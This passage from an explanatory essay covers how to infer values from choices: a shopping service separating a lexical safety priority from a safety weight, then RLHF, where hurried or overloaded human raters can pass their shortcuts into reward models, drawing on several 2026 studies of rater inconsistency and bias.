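The service should offer very large compensation in some questions. The choices above can't separate a lexical priority from a safety weight of 0.95, since both lead to A 90% of the time. The service could offer a product one point less safe along with something far outside the usual range, such as a year of free groceries. It should ask without a time limit, because a hurried customer who looks only at safety will refuse any offer, and that refusal shows nothing about their values. One acceptance could be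 a mistake, so the service should repeat the offer on another day.

The service should also record how long customers take and what they look at, because different motives can lead to the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice calling Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand. If we could see whether she was calculating from the cards or reading Bob's confidence, we could tell which motive she had, provided we were right about what each step in her thinking meant. For a shopper, the nearest equivalent is the list of ratings they opened. An unopened comfort rating is consistent with both a shortcut and a lexical priority, but a customer who studies comfort for a minute and then takes A has at least not skipped it to save time.

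Finally, the service should report how uncertain it is, especially when conditions never varied. If it has only receipts from a crowded shop, it should report that a priority and a shortcut both remain possible, rather than give a single safety weight with a narrow interval. It can still buy E instead of F, since E is the better choice under every hypothesis it is considering. It should ask before choosing between A and B. It can't average the two hypotheses, because a lexical priority has no exchange rate between safety and comfort.

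### Hurried and overloaded raters

Companies that train language models on human judgements face the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the company trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the standard method assumes that each judgement is a noisy reading of a difference in quality, the same assumption the logit model makes. If raters take shortcuts, the reward model can learn those shortcuts as if they were values.

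Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many judgements aren't stable preferences, and list time pressure among the causes of snap judgements. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The result therefore depends a lot on whose judgements are kept, though this doesn't show that the remaining verdicts are right.

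They recommend repeating questions, rewording them and changing their order, and giving less weight to raters whose answers change. These checks catch careless raters but miss those who use the same shortcut every time. A rater who is always rushed and always prefers the more cautious-sounding response would pass them all. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about raters who consistently read "helpful" to mean "informative". The company could find the rushed rater only by giving the same person more time on some comparisons.

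*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows mathematically that if sustained strain shifts raters' preferences in one direction, the shift can enter the learned reward and change how likely the model is to give one response rather than another. The argument applies to any systematic shift, including one caused by deadlines. But the paper is a framework for audits, and it acknowledges that models may differ in emotional style for other reasons, such as their earlier training data. An auditor who sees only the finished model would have trouble tracing a habit back to tired raters.

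There is some evidence that mental load affects how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that taught people to judge behaviour either by how much reward it earns or by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Both lessons influenced people's judgements in the setting where they had learned them, but only the lesson about earned reward still did when people also had to learn about a new setting. The researchers hypothesise that learning the harder model, the one about falling short, and then a new setting tired people out. Participants' answers to a survey about mental strain support this. If this is right, a company can't count on careful instructions to keep overloaded raters from switching to an easier way of judging.
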